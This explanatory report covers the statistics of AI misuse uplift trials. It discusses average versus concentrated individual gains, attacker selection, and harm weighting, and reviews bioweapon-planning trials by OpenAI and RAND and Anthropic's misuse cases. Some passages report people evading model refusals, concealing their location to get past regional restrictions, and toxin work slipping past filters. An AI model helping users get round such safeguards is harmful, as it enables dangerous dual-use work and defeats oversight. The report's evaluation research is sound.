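# Average uplift and rare high-gain individuals in AI misuse trials

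## What does an uplift trial measure?

An uplift trial is an experiment that randomly assigns people to work on a task with or without AI and compares their results. "Uplift" is how much better a person performs with access to AI than the same person would have performed without it. Researchers have run such trials in software development, legal work and customer service. This report covers misuse trials, which test whether a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, would help someone with little training do serious harm, for instance with a biological weapon.

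The leading AI companies have tied the release of their most advanced models to risk thresholds, so they need a way to tell whether a model has reached one. An easy way is to use a benchmark, a fixed set of questions put to the model. A good score may show that the model can explain why an experiment failed, but it doesn't show whether a beginner would think to ask, understand the answer and be able to carry it out in the lab. To find that out, researchers have to give beginners the model and observe what they manage to do.

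For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who run uplift studies. The interviews covered 16 studies, 15 of them randomised controlled trials (RCTs). The smallest study had fewer than 20 participants, the largest had nearly 5,000, and the median was 110. Seven of the 16 dealt in some way with worst-case misuse.

### How a trial runs

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, describe a trial with a typical design. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had little or no laboratory experience. Everyone received safety training and a four-hour lesson in using LLMs. After this training, the researchers randomly assigned 77 people to the AI group and 76 to the internet-only group.

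The internet-only group could search Google, watch YouTube and read discussion forums, but not post in them. The study's laptops and network blocked LLMs, email and messaging. The AI group had the same internet plus the current models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Participants worked alone on five laboratory tasks in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They knew the goal of each task but got no instructions for reaching it. Assessors judged the results against fixed criteria without knowing which group each participant was in. The researchers pre-registered their main outcome, which means they recorded in advance that they would measure completion of the three core tasks, so that they could not pick a more flattering result afterwards. They compared the two groups' success rates with a statistical test and found no significant difference.

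Many trials score a written plan rather than laboratory work. For *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), 527 non-experts wrote plans, and experts rated each plan four to six times without knowing whether a model had helped. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) One group worked with the model from the start, and another never had it. A third, the crossover group, wrote a plan without the model on the first day and revised it with the model on the second, so the researchers could study help with writing a plan separately from help with improving one.

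The comparison group gets the internet because a would-be attacker already has it, and the trial is meant to measure what AI adds to that. Keeping AI out of that group's internet access is getting harder. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a reporting standard for AI evaluations (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), notes that some researchers limit the comparison group to "2023 level online resources", since search engines now have AI built in and AI writes a growing share of web pages. Participants can also cheat by opening a chatbot at home. If AI helps, every such lapse improves the internet-only group's results and makes the measured uplift too small.

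### Two outcomes for each person, one of them unseen

Statisticians use potential outcomes to describe what a trial is meant to estimate. Each participant has two: Y(1), the result they would get with AI, and Y(0), the result they would get without it. The individual effect is the difference, Y(1) − Y(0). If a participant would score 55 with AI and 40 without it, their individual effect is 15 points.

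Researchers never see that 15, because they record only the 55 if chance puts her in the AI group, or only the 40 if it puts her in the internet-only group. *Statistics and Causal Inference* (Holland, 1986) calls this the fundamental problem of causal inference. Testing her twice doesn't really solve it, because she has already had practice by the second attempt. *Causal quartets* (Gelman, Hullman and Kennedy, 2023) makes this point about all designs that compare people with themselves.

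The average is another matter, thanks to a piece of arithmetic:

average of [Y(1) − Y(0)] = average of Y(1) − average of Y(0)

The left side is the average effect, and computing it directly would require both outcomes for every person. The right side requires only two separate averages, which can come from different people. Random assignment makes the AI group a random sample of all participants, so its mean score estimates the average of Y(1) for all of them. The internet-only group's mean estimates the average of Y(0) in the same way. Subtracting the internet-only mean from the AI mean gives an estimate of the average effect that is correct on average across all possible random assignments. When the outcome is success or failure, the two means are success rates, and the rate without AI is the base rate.

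The best score in the AI group minus the best score in the internet-only group does not generally equal the largest individual effect. It compares two different people, and the difference may have little to do with how much either of them gained, or would have gained, from AI.

Estimating average uplift requires that one person's assignment not affect another's result. This condition fails if AI users pass tips to friends in the internet-only group. The AI also has to be the same for everyone in the AI group. One practitioner whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed had seen that, after an update that left a model's name unchanged, the model started refusing requests it used to answer.

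The average uplift measured in a trial describes only the people who took part. As Gelman and colleagues write, the average "depends on who is being averaged over." This matters a lot for misuse, because researchers cannot recruit the people who would actually attempt an attack. They instead recruit students and professionals, who have different motives and constraints.

### Significance, power and missed effects

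Two randomly chosen groups will differ somewhat even if AI has no effect, because one will happen to include more of the able people. The p-value helps researchers compare the observed difference with what chance alone could produce. Under the definition in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016), the p-value in an uplift trial is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one, if AI had no effect and every other assumption behind the test were also correct. By convention, researchers call a result "statistically significant" when the p-value is 0.05 or less. People often misread a p-value of 0.40 as a 40% chance that AI has no effect. The calculation assumes that AI has no effect, so it can't give the probability that this assumption is true.

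A confidence interval is usually more informative than a p-value. It gives the range of effect sizes that fit the data reasonably well. Each effect size inside a 95% interval would, if tested, produce a p-value above 0.05. Over many trials, 95% of such intervals would contain the true effect, provided the assumptions hold. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, the AI group's success rate on the main outcome was 0.79 times that of the internet-only group, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. Those data are compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter to AI multiplying it by about two and a half.

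A trial that finds no significant difference may have missed a real effect, which is called a false negative. Statistical power is the probability that a trial will detect an effect of a given size if the effect exists, and researchers often aim for 80%. Gelman and colleagues describe a doctor who planned a drug trial with 126 patients, enough for 80% power if the drug raised survival by 25 percentage points. He saw no need for more patients because he was confident that if the drug worked at all, it would work very well. By the same calculation, his trial would have had only about a 20% chance of detecting a 10-point improvement, which most patients would welcome.

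Several small uplift trials can provide evidence when combined, even if none is statistically significant alone. Romero-Severson and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, say their pilot was too small to yield statistically significant results. Greenland and colleagues give the example of five studies that each have a p-value of 0.10 but together give a p-value of 0.01.

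Halsey (2025), in *Saying ‘no’ with confidence*, points out that an ordinary p-value can only count against the hypothesis of no effect. Showing that an effect is absent, or too small to matter, requires a different kind of test. In an equivalence test, researchers first name the smallest effect they would care about, then check whether the data rule out effects at least that large.

The choice of significance cut-off also involves a trade-off between missed effects and false alarms. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a set of 33 recommendations for trials like these, lowers the usual cut-off from 0.05 to 0.005 for new claims about what AI does, because early false positives could mislead a young field. With the same number of participants, a stricter cut-off produces more false negatives. That may be worthwhile in a study of office productivity,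 but in a misuse trial false negatives are the more dangerous error because they can make a harmful model look safe.

### What organisations mean by "uplift"

*Principles and Guidelines* uses documents from 2024 and 2025 to show that organisations disagree on what "uplift" means. RAND, an American research institute, counted any increase in human performance from access to AI. The UK AI Safety Institute, a government body now called the AI Security Institute, used the term for studies of how bad actors might use AI to carry out harmful tasks in the real world. Anthropic applied it to CBRN risks without saying how to measure it. OpenAI seldom used the word, and when it did, it meant the change in a model's own performance from one version to the next, with no human participant. In machine learning, "uplift modelling" is an established name for estimating which individuals respond most to a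 treatment.

The preferred term in the guidelines is "treatment effect", because "uplift" implies that performance improves, and AI can also leave it unchanged or make it worse.

Romero-Severson and colleagues also distinguish uplift in knowledge from what they call "real uplift", which includes the practical skill that normally takes years of lab work to acquire. A trial that scores written plans can provide little evidence of real uplift.

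Gupta and colleagues call uplift "material" only if the difference on at least one of their measures of plan quality is statistically significant at the 5% level, after a correction for the number of comparisons, and amounts to at least 10% of the measure's range. Both conditions must hold for new plans and for revised ones. The size requirement is sensible, because even a trivial difference will be statistically significant in a big enough trial. But Gupta and colleagues define material uplift as an increase in "an adversary's capability", in the singular, while the 10% requirement applies to a difference between averages. The average gain is close to each individual's gain if everyone gains about the same amount, but the two can differ widely if effects vary from person to person (statisticians call such effects heterogeneous).

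### The same average in two groups of 1,000

If we could see how each of 1,000 people would score both with and without AI, we might find that AI adds 1 point to every score. We might instead find that it adds 100 points to the scores of 10 people and nothing to the other 990.

| | People who gain | Gain per person | Total gain | Average effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even gains | 1,000 | 1 point | 1,000 points | 1 point |
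| Concentrated gains | 10 | 100 points | 1,000 points | 1 point |

The average effect is 1 point in both cases. Adding participants would narrow the confidence interval around 1 point in each case, but the average still would not distinguish them.

Now add a success threshold, the score at which an attack would work. Say that everyone scores between 40 and 60 without AI and that the threshold is 120. With even gains nobody comes near it. With concentrated gains ten people pass it, all of whom would have failed on their own. These ten are high-gain individuals, people whose individual effect is far above the average. (A high-gain individual is not the same as a high scorer. A trained chemist who would score 150 with or without AI has gained nothing.)

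Gelman and colleagues draw four patterns of individual effects, all with an average of 0.1. The effect is constant in the first, varies mildly in the second, varies widely from positive to negative in the third, and is zero for most people but large for a few in the fourth. They stress that nobody can draw these patterns from raw data because individual effects are hidden, which also makes it easy to assume that the effect is the same for everyone.

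The same problem arises when the outcome is success or failure. If the doctor's drug raises survival from 30% to 55%, the simplest reading is that among 1,000 patients, 300 would live anyway, 450 would die anyway, and the drug saves the other 250. The average gain of 25 points then comes entirely from a quarter of the patients. A drug that saves 350 people and kills 100 would produce the same gain.

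There is some reason to expect that AI helps some people with dangerous tasks more than others, though this is an empirical question. One practitioner told Paskov and colleagues that a person who had never used generative AI would probably show little uplift, but might succeed after six months of learning to use it. Paskov and colleagues also note that policy decisions in this area often depend on rare or adversarial behaviour rather than average effects. The trials mostly estimate averages. Can they capture the risk that a few motivated people gain a great deal from AI, and if not, what would?

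## When does misuse risk depend on a few people rather than on the average?

Under some conditions, the average effect is the only number anyone needs. Suppose that 1,000 people attempt an attack, and that a trial has measured real success among people just like them: 2% succeed without AI and 3% succeed with it. AI then adds about 10 successful attacks. In general, N attempts yield

extra successes = N × (p1 − p0)

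where p1 is the success rate with AI and p0 is the success rate without it. It doesn't matter who gets the gains. The expected number of extra successes is 10 whether AI raises everyone's chance by 1 percentage point or raises 20 people's chances by 50 points each and does nothing for the other 980.

So anyone who thinks averages miss the risk has to find a fault in this argument. It assumes that the trial measures real success, that attackers resemble the participants, and that every success is equally harmful. It is also useful only if a trial can measure p1 − p0 accurately.

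### Scores instead of successes

Every misuse trial measures a proxy for successful attacks, such as experts' ratings of a written plan. A plan that experts rate 5 out of 9 may be better than one they rate 4 but still not good enough to succeed.

Say that scores without AI follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 4 and a standard deviation (SD, a measure of spread) of 1.5, and that only plans scoring above 8 would work. AI might change the scores in two ways:

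| | Mean | SD | Share above 8 | People above 8 per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 4 | 1.5 | 0.4% | 4 |
| AI raises every score by half a point | 4.5 | 1.5 | 1.0% | 10 |
| AI widens the spread | 4 | 2 | 2.3% | 23 |

In the last row, the average effect is zero. A trial that compared mean scores would correctly find no difference, yet nearly six times as many people pass the threshold. This requires AI to help some people and hinder others. If people's gains are unrelated to their scores without AI, the individual effects need an SD of about 1.3 points, so about half of the participants would do worse with AI, which is a strong assumption. It seems more plausible that AI would raise both the mean and the SD. If it raised the mean to 4.5 and the SD to 2, 4% of people would score above 8.

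Researchers can fix this by counting the people who score above 8 instead of averaging the scores. The difference between the two groups' shares above the threshold is also an average effect, and it's the one that belongs in the formula. Hong and colleagues took this approach in their laboratory trial by counting completed tasks. On a rating scale, though, nobody knows where the threshold for a real attack lies, and the comparison depends on it. If plans scoring above 6 would work, the two kinds of AI in the table would be equally dangerous, each with about 16% of people over the threshold. A high threshold also leaves very few successes to count.

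### Who makes an attempt

Attackers choose themselves, and the traits that lead someone to attempt an attack may also affect how much they gain from AI. Let w be a person's propensity to attempt an attack, and let τ (tau) be their individual effect, here the number of percentage points that AI adds to their chance of success. Weighting each person's effect by their propensity gives

average effect among attackers = E[τ] + Cov(w, τ) / E[w]

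E stands for the average over the whole population, so a trial on a random sample of that population would estimate E[τ]. Cov(w, τ), the covariance of w and τ, is positive if the people more likely to attempt an attack tend to gain more from AI, and negative if they tend to gain less.

Suppose 1% of people would gain 50 points and everyone else would gain nothing. The average effect is then 0.5 points. Now suppose this 1% are also 20 times as likely as others to attempt an attack. In a group of 100 people, the one high-gain individual has a weight of 20 and the other 99 have a weight of 1 each, for a total of 119. The average effect among attackers is therefore 20/119 of 50 points, or 8.4 points. The formula gives the same answer, because E[w] is 1.19, the covariance is 9.4, and 0.5 + 9.4/1.19 = 8.4. A perfectly accurate trial on the general population would understate the effect among attackers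 by a factor of almost 17.

There are reasons to expect some positive covariance between how much a person gains from AI and how likely they are to attempt an attack. A person determined enough to spend a year on an attack may also be willing to spend months learning to use a chatbot well. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, points out that people are less likely to try if they expect a year's work and a 1% chance of success than if they expect three months' work and a 20% chance. A person whose prospects improve that much because of AI therefore has more reason to attempt an attack.

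But the covariance can also be negative. Suppose that 20% of people are experts to whom AI adds nothing, and that the other 80% gain 5 points each, for an average of 4. If the experts are 10 times as likely to attempt an attack, the average gain among attackers is only 1.4 points, so the trial's average overstates the danger. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has argued that a boost to even one expert could be enough to matter, but by this arithmetic the boost adds to the risk only to the extent that the expert might attempt an attack.

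If researchers knew w, they could correct for it by weighting the participants, much as pollsters weight a sample that has too few young people, but nobody knows w for individuals. Weighting also can't help if the sample contains no high-gain individuals, and a random sample of 100 people has about a 37% chance of missing a group that makes up 1% of the population. Recruiting people who resemble attackers would make the sample more likely to include high-gain individuals, provided researchers know which traits to look for.

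### Harm per success

One successful attack may kill nobody and another may kill thousands. If h is the harm a person would do by succeeding, and w now means the number of attempts they can be expected to make, then

expected extra harm = sum over all people of w × τ × h

Suppose two people will each make one attempt. AI adds 10 percentage points to the first person's chance of success, and success would kill 5 people. It adds 1 point to the second person's chance, but success would kill 10,000. The average effect is 5.5 points. AI adds 0.5 expected deaths through the first person and 100 through the second, so nearly all the added risk comes from the person with the smaller gain. Someone looking for the largest individual effects on the chance of success would therefore miss the person who adds the most risk.

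If h is unrelated to who attempts an attack or who gains, we can still use the average effect, because expected extra harm is the number of extra successes times the average harm. But an uplift trial can't measure h, and average harm is hard to estimate when it depends on a few huge events. Righetti compared several estimates of how deadly natural epidemics are, as a guide to deliberate ones. Most of the averages lay between 1 million and 4.5 million deaths per epidemic. Without the small chance of an epidemic that kills more than 100 million people, they fell to between 0.4 million and 1.1 million.

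The formula also holds w and h fixed. AI might persuade more people to try, or lead them to choose a more harmful attack. The full comparison for each person is w × p × h with AI minus w × p × h without it, and a trial can at best measure the change in p.

### Small effects and many attempts

A gain can also be too small for a trial to detect and still be large enough to matter. If AI adds 0.1 percentage points to everyone's chance of success, a trial with 5,000 participants, split evenly, would have two or three extra successes in the AI group, too few to distinguish from luck. Over 10,000 real attempts, the same gain would lead to 10 extra successful attacks. The average is the right measure of risk here, and the trial misses the gain because it has too few participants, not because the gain is concentrated in a few people.

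Cybercrime fits this description fairly well, because attempts are common. Anthropic alone banned 832 accounts for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. In biology, attempts are few, and a 0.1-percentage-point increase in the success rate over 10 attempts adds only 0.01 expected successful attacks. If one successful attack would kill a million people, though, that is still 10,000 expected deaths.

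### How rare biological attacks have been

*Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* draws on a 2015 risk analysis that lists 24 biocrimes between 1990 and 2015 and another 42 bioterrorism incidents between 1972 and 2014, or about one of each per year. Many of these events were hoaxes, threats or attacks that hurt nobody. Only one of the bioterrorism incidents, the anthrax letters of 2001, caused any deaths. *From pandemics to preparedness*, a 2025 review, reports 33 terrorist attacks with biological agents from 1970 to 2019. Righetti cites nine deaths for the same years.

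Public records miss some attempts, including those that police stop quietly or that people abandon. Righetti counts about eight public incidents involving ricin, a plant toxin, in the United States this century, but some experts he spoke to felt strongly that more than ten people a year actually intend to use it. Forecasts, however, have been too high. *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019) describes how senior public figures and political scientists predicted a mass-casualty attack with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons within five or ten years. About 25 years later, the anthrax letters, which killed five people, were still the deadliest biological attack.

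Because there are so few attempts, the average over the attacker population covers only a handful of people, who may be very different from one another. The best-known cases differ a good deal.

Aum Shinrikyo was a rich and patient Japanese religious sect that, by Righetti's figures, spent about $60 million in today's money on weapons of mass destruction. Its chemical weapons worked, but its biological programme failed. Zanders, in *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*, records seven deaths from the sect's release of the nerve agent sarin in the town of Matsumoto in 1994, and 13 deaths and more than 5,500 injuries from its attack on the Tokyo underground in 1995. *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit, suggests that the biological failure has received far less attention than the chemical attacks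 partly because so little information was available. The main account is *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy Secretary, led the project, and his team interviewed leading members of the sect, some of them on death row. According to CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), Danzig said at the launch that a trained chemist can follow a recipe, but growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel". If he is right, Aum's biologists were plausible candidates for a large individual effect, since they had money and motivation but lacked a practical skill, though this does not show that a chatbot could have taught it to them.

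The 2001 anthrax letters suggest the opposite. The Justice Department concluded in 2010 that Bruce Ivins had acted alone in the attacks, which killed five people and sickened 17 others. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. closes case on anthrax letters* describes Ivins as a US Army medical researcher who died in July 2008, as investigators were closing in. The case never went to trial. If the department's conclusion is correct, the only attacker in the bioterrorism list who killed anyone was an expert with little to gain from AI.

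Some attackers needed neither wealth nor rare expertise. In 1984 followers of the Rajneeshee movement contaminated salad bars in The Dalles, Oregon, with salmonella, though nobody died. Turner, Marinconz and Shimp (2025), in *The 1984 Rajneeshee Bioterrorism Attack*, call it one of the largest bioterrorism incidents in US history and stress that a small, highly motivated group with limited resources carried it out.

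All three cases support the claim that attackers are unusual people. They don't show whether the covariance is positive or negative, because Aum's biologists might have gained a lot from AI, while Ivins would probably have gained very little.

### Righetti's model of lone attackers

Righetti, a researcher at the non-profit GovAI, has tried to put numbers on the terms that a trial leaves out. He considers only individuals and groups of up to five people who engineer a virus and cause an epidemic with more than 10,000 deaths. His model multiplies six quantities:

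- the number of people with a given education and enough money
- the share of them who could make a known virus in a laboratory
- the share of those who would also get past real-world obstacles, such as the police
- the share who would try in a given year
- the chance that a release becomes an epidemic
- the number of deaths if it does

He estimated these from case studies, comparisons with other kinds of violence, and a survey of 46 experts and 22 "superforecasters", people with strong records in forecasting. He then asked what would change if a trial found that AI enabled an extra 10% of graduates in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM) to make an influenza virus within three months, and another found that AI helped them write satisfactory attack plans. These are his best guesses for the quantities that differ between groups and that AI would change:

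| | Biology PhDs | STEM graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could make the virus, without AI | 20% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Could make the virus, with AI | 40% | 11% | 1% |
| Would try in a year, without AI | 0.3 per million | 0.03 per million | 0.01 per million |
| Would try in a year, with AI | 0.3 per million | 0.06 per million | 0.02 per million |

In Righetti's simulations, the number of people able to carry out such an attack rises from 89,000 to 981,000. The annual chance of an epidemic rises from 0.15% to 1.05%, and expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. The 1.05% figure is very uncertain, with a 90% range from 0.15% to almost 13%. Six experts and five superforecasters who reviewed the model gave somewhat lower estimates, with a median rise from 0.1% to 0.6%. They had read a draft of Righetti's reasoning first, so their agreement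 is weaker evidence than agreement between independent estimates would be.

The model partly supports the use of averages, because its main input is an average effect of 10 percentage points. If graduates are at all likely to attack, small improvements among 20 million of them matter more than large ones among a few hundred people.

In the model, biology PhDs make up fewer than one in 1,000 people but account for roughly 70% of the chance of an attack without AI. With AI, multiplying the best guesses gives STEM graduates about 60% of the chance of an attack. On the same guesses, AI adds an average of 1.7 percentage points to the chance of making the virus across everyone in the model, and 3.3 points among people who would attempt an attack, using the attempt rates without AI. The covariance in the selection formula is therefore positive, mainly because the largest group rarely attempts an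 attack and gains little. A trial that sampled everyone would underestimate the gain among attackers, while one that recruited only STEM graduates would find 10 points, three times the figure for attackers.

These groups are broad, and Righetti's survey suggests that without AI the risk within them is concentrated too. Of the attackers who put in one month of effort, he estimates that 32% would keep going for three months and 8% for a year. The median respondent gave a STEM graduate a 0.8% chance of making the virus after three months of work and a 7% chance after twelve. Together, these estimates imply that 63% of the predicted successes among STEM graduates come from people who work at it for at least a year. An eight-week trial like that of Hong and colleagues can't show what such people would do with AI in their tenth month. Righetti concludes instead that, because most novices would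 give up early, AI could greatly raise their overall success rate only if it also helped those who would otherwise stop after three to six months.

Capability and willingness also multiply each other's effects. In the model, raising only the laboratory success of STEM graduates to 10% gives fewer than 10,000 expected deaths a year. Raising only their attempt rate to one per million gives fewer than 33,000, and raising both gives more than 100,000. In the main scenario, Righetti assumes that AI would double the attempt rates of everyone except the PhDs. Without that assumption, his best guesses give an annual chance of about 0.7% instead of 1.1%.

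The attempt rates are also among the least certain numbers in the model. For STEM graduates, the estimate is based partly on about two comparable cases in 30 years, and Righetti's 90% range runs from a tenth of his best guess to ten times it. A larger uplift trial would not narrow that range.

### The scientists in Anthropic's threat report

Companies that run AI models can see who uses them for dangerous work, which trials can't show. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) includes five cases of researchers who used its model Claude for biology that could serve either medicine or weapons. Three cases involved viruses and two involved toxins or venoms. The users were working scientists in regions where Anthropic doesn't offer its models, and they or their suppliers had hidden their location. Anthropic does not assert that any of them intended harm, so they are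 not known to belong to the attacker population.

The cases differ in how much help the users got. In one, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages about bird flu with Claude over several weeks. Anthropic's filters blocked this kind of work on its stronger models, and the company judged that the weaker ones gave "primarily clerical assistance" with data analysis, ideas and study design. In another, a customer of a reseller used a much stronger model, Opus 5, to draft an entire grant application for virus research in about an hour, including the central hypothesis, experimental design and statistical plan. In a third, the filters blocked a request for help with a grant application, though Claude later helped edit the project's research outputs. The two toxin projects went ahead largely unimpeded because Anthropic had designed the filters mainly to keep novices from making known weapons.

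The grant application written in an hour is the most striking of these, but it doesn't show how much AI helped the customer, because Anthropic saw only what the customer produced with AI. An experienced virologist might have written an equally good application in a few weeks without it. In that case, AI would have saved a lot of time but added little to the chance that the experiments work. The "clerical" verdict on the bird flu case is also the company's estimate, since there was no comparison group.

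We also can't tell from these cases how common large gains are, because Anthropic chose them for being notable. When it searched 30 days of activity linked to adversarial state institutions, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Anthropic can also describe only the users it catches, and it notes that more sophisticated actors are better at hiding their intentions. It does not take the cases as evidence that biological threats with help from Claude are imminent.

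These cases are better evidence about selection. The people in them were trained and persistent, and most appear to have had institutions behind them, so they are very different from the undergraduates in the trial by Hong and colleagues. If anyone like them did turn to weapons, the relevant measure would be how much AI helps experts. Righetti assumed that AI would double the laboratory success rate of biology PhDs, but he had no trial of PhDs to support this. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic's latest risk report concludes that the company's models may give significant uplift to "relevant threat actors" but can't yet "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise.

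## What have trials of planning and computer tasks shown about averages and top scorers?

In January 2024, OpenAI and RAND separately published the first controlled trials of whether chatbots help people plan a biological attack. Both tested models from 2023, which are now so outdated that we can learn little about current AI from the average effects. The trials still matter because both reported their top scorers' results as well as the averages, and the top scorers' results are easy to misinterpret.

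### OpenAI's count of high scores

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a trial with 100 participants. Half were experts with a biology PhD and professional laboratory experience, and half were students who had taken at least one university biology course. Within each half, the researchers randomly assigned 25 people to use GPT-4 and the internet, and 25 to use the internet alone. Each person had up to five hours to answer five questions, one on each stage of creating a biological threat. Specialists marked the answers from 1 to 10 for accuracy without knowing who had used GPT-4. A score of 10 meant the answer included every key step.

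With GPT-4, the experts scored 0.88 points higher on average and the students 0.25 points higher. Neither gain was statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift" in accuracy. But most of the experts' average gain could have come from a few experts who gained much more than the rest.

An appendix to the trial examines whether GPT-4 increased the number of dangerously good answers. The researchers write that they could not use their analysis of mean accuracy to answer this question. Strictly, only a 10 counted as success, but they also considered scores close to 10 worrying, so they set their threshold for concern at 8. They counted how many of each participant's five answers reached 8, then compared the counts in the two groups. They also compared the share of participants who reached 8 on each question, and repeated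 the analysis with other thresholds.

OpenAI switched to a better measure of risk, counting how many scores reached a high threshold, but had too few high scores to conclude much. At thresholds of 9 and 10 it learned almost nothing, because very few people scored that high on any question except the first. At 7 and 8, experts with GPT-4 reached the threshold more often than experts without it. The effect on the total counts was "moderately large" but not statistically significant.

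The counts also don't show whether any one person got every stage right, as an attacker would need to. Four experts might pass the threshold on one question and four different experts on the next. Even someone with high scores on all five questions would not have had a complete plan, because the researchers deliberately based each question on a different biological agent.

The marking scheme may also have given low scores to some of the most capable participants, because anyone who missed an early step got no points for the later steps in that part of the answer. Walsh (2024), who assessed both trials for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, points out that a person who made one early mistake and got everything else right would score about the same as a person who got nothing right. A real attacker with months to spare might find and correct that mistake.

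The experts' average gain from AI was more than three times the students', but the difference may not be due to expertise, because the two groups used different versions of GPT-4. The experts had a research version that answered dangerous questions directly, while the students had the public version and spent a fair amount of time trying to get round its refusals. By one automated count, about 10% of the students' conversations included a refusal, against 1% of the experts'. The students were also older and better educated than OpenAI had intended, with a median age of 25.

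Participants in the AI group also varied widely in how much they used GPT-4. Some never consulted it, and others relied on it entirely and opened no web pages. OpenAI let them choose, reasoning that real attackers would choose for themselves too. The average effect therefore measures the benefit of having access to GPT-4, and someone who used it heavily could have gained much more or much less.

### Marcus's objections

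Marcus thought the trial should worry people more than OpenAI's summary suggested. He first objected to the statistical correction. If researchers run 20 tests of something that has no effect, they can expect one to give a p-value below 0.05 by chance. The Bonferroni correction guards against this by dividing 0.05 by the number of tests. OpenAI made 50 comparisons, covering two groups of people, five questions and five measures. If it corrected for all 50, a result would have needed a p-value below 0.001 to count as statistically significant.

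Marcus argues that this correction is meant for studies that test many things with no particular hypothesis. OpenAI had one obvious question, which was whether GPT-4 makes people more accurate. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if it had tested only that measure and made no correction.

Marcus's argument is stronger. Total accuracy is the natural measure for OpenAI's question, and a significance cut-off meant for dozens of tests makes it very hard for a trial of this size to detect an effect. OpenAI also notes that missing a real danger may be worse than a false alarm. Still, an uncorrected test is convincing only if the researchers pre-registered it, and Marcus himself calls for a follow-up with more experts and a single pre-registered test.

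A significant average would not show whether a few people gained a lot, however, which is the subject of Marcus's second objection. He writes that it would be "huge" if even one malicious expert got "over the hump" and created a deadly pathogen. He points to one question on which 4 of the 25 experts with GPT-4 reached the threshold, compared with 1 of 25 without it. On one reading of the trial, he says, GPT-4 made experts four times more likely to succeed at that task.

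We can check how surprising this result is with Fisher's exact test. Five of the 50 experts reached the threshold. If GPT-4 made no difference, the same five would have reached it whichever group they were in, and only chance decided how many of them ended up with GPT-4. Write C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k people from n. Then

P(at least 4 of the 5 in the AI group) = [C(25,4) × C(25,1) + C(25,5)] / C(50,5) = (316,250 + 53,130) / 2,118,760 = 0.17

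Chance alone would produce a split this favourable to GPT-4 about one time in six. Counting equally lopsided splits in either direction gives a p-value of 0.35. An approximate 95% confidence interval for the ratio of success rates runs from 0.5 to 33, so the data are compatible with GPT-4 halving the success rate or multiplying it by about 30. Marcus also picked this comparison from a table of ten (five questions for each of the two groups), which makes it more likely that a striking result arose by chance.

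He also points out that more experts reached the threshold with GPT-4 than without it on all five questions, and that five coins all land tails only one time in 32. That comparison assumes the five results are independent, but the same 50 people answered every question. If chance put a few especially able experts in the AI group, they would tend to raise its results on all five. The probability of getting this pattern by chance is therefore higher than one in 32, though we would need each person's scores to calculate how much higher.

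### RAND's top-scoring team

Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024), in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, studied teams instead of individuals. Fifteen teams of three researchers played attackers, such as a doomsday cult or a terrorist group, in one of four scenarios. Each team had seven weeks to write an attack plan, and each member could work on it for up to 80 hours. The main comparison used 12 teams, three in each scenario. One had only the internet, one had the internet and an LLM called model A, and one had the internet and another LLM called model B.

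The other three teams had AI and worked on the third scenario. Two of them had operational experience but knew little about biology or LLMs. The researchers added the third team partway through, after seeing other teams struggle to get useful help from the models. Its members were skilled at getting around refusals but had no background in biology or operations.

Eight experts rated the plans on a scale from 1 to 9, four judging each plan's biological feasibility and four its operational feasibility. The overall score is the geometric mean of the two ratings (the square root of their product), which penalises lopsided plans. For example, ratings of 5 and 1 give 2.2, while 3 and 3 give 3.

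| | Internet only | With model A | With model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario 1 | 3.21 | 2.87 | 1.98 |
| Scenario 2 | 4.32 | 5.11 | 3.24 |
| Scenario 3 | 3.57 | 2.37 | 3.24 |
| Scenario 4 | 2.99 | 4.22 | 3.37 |
| Average of these teams | 3.52 | 3.64 | 2.96 |
| Inexperienced teams (scenario 3) | – | 2.12 | 1.25 |
| Team of LLM experts (scenario 3) | – | – | 5.24 |

Across the 12 main teams, those with AI averaged 3.30 and those without it 3.52, which was not a statistically significant difference (p = 0.64). No team wrote a plan that the experts considered satisfactory, which required a score of about 7. Mouton and colleagues estimate that the trial was large enough to detect a difference of about 1 point, but that detecting one as small as 0.22 would have taken ten times as many teams.

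The team of LLM experts got the highest score of all 15 teams, and the runner-up also had AI. This is weak evidence that AI produces the best plans, because 11 of the 15 teams had AI. If AI made no difference, there would still be a 52% chance that the top two teams both had it (11/15 × 10/14). The five lowest-scoring teams also had AI.

AI could still have widened the spread of scores without raising the average, which would put more people over a high threshold. Among the 12 main teams, the standard deviation was larger with AI (about 1.0) than without it (about 0.6), but four internet-only teams are too few to measure a spread. Even if the true spreads were equal and the scores roughly normally distributed, a gap at least this large in the same direction would appear about one time in five.

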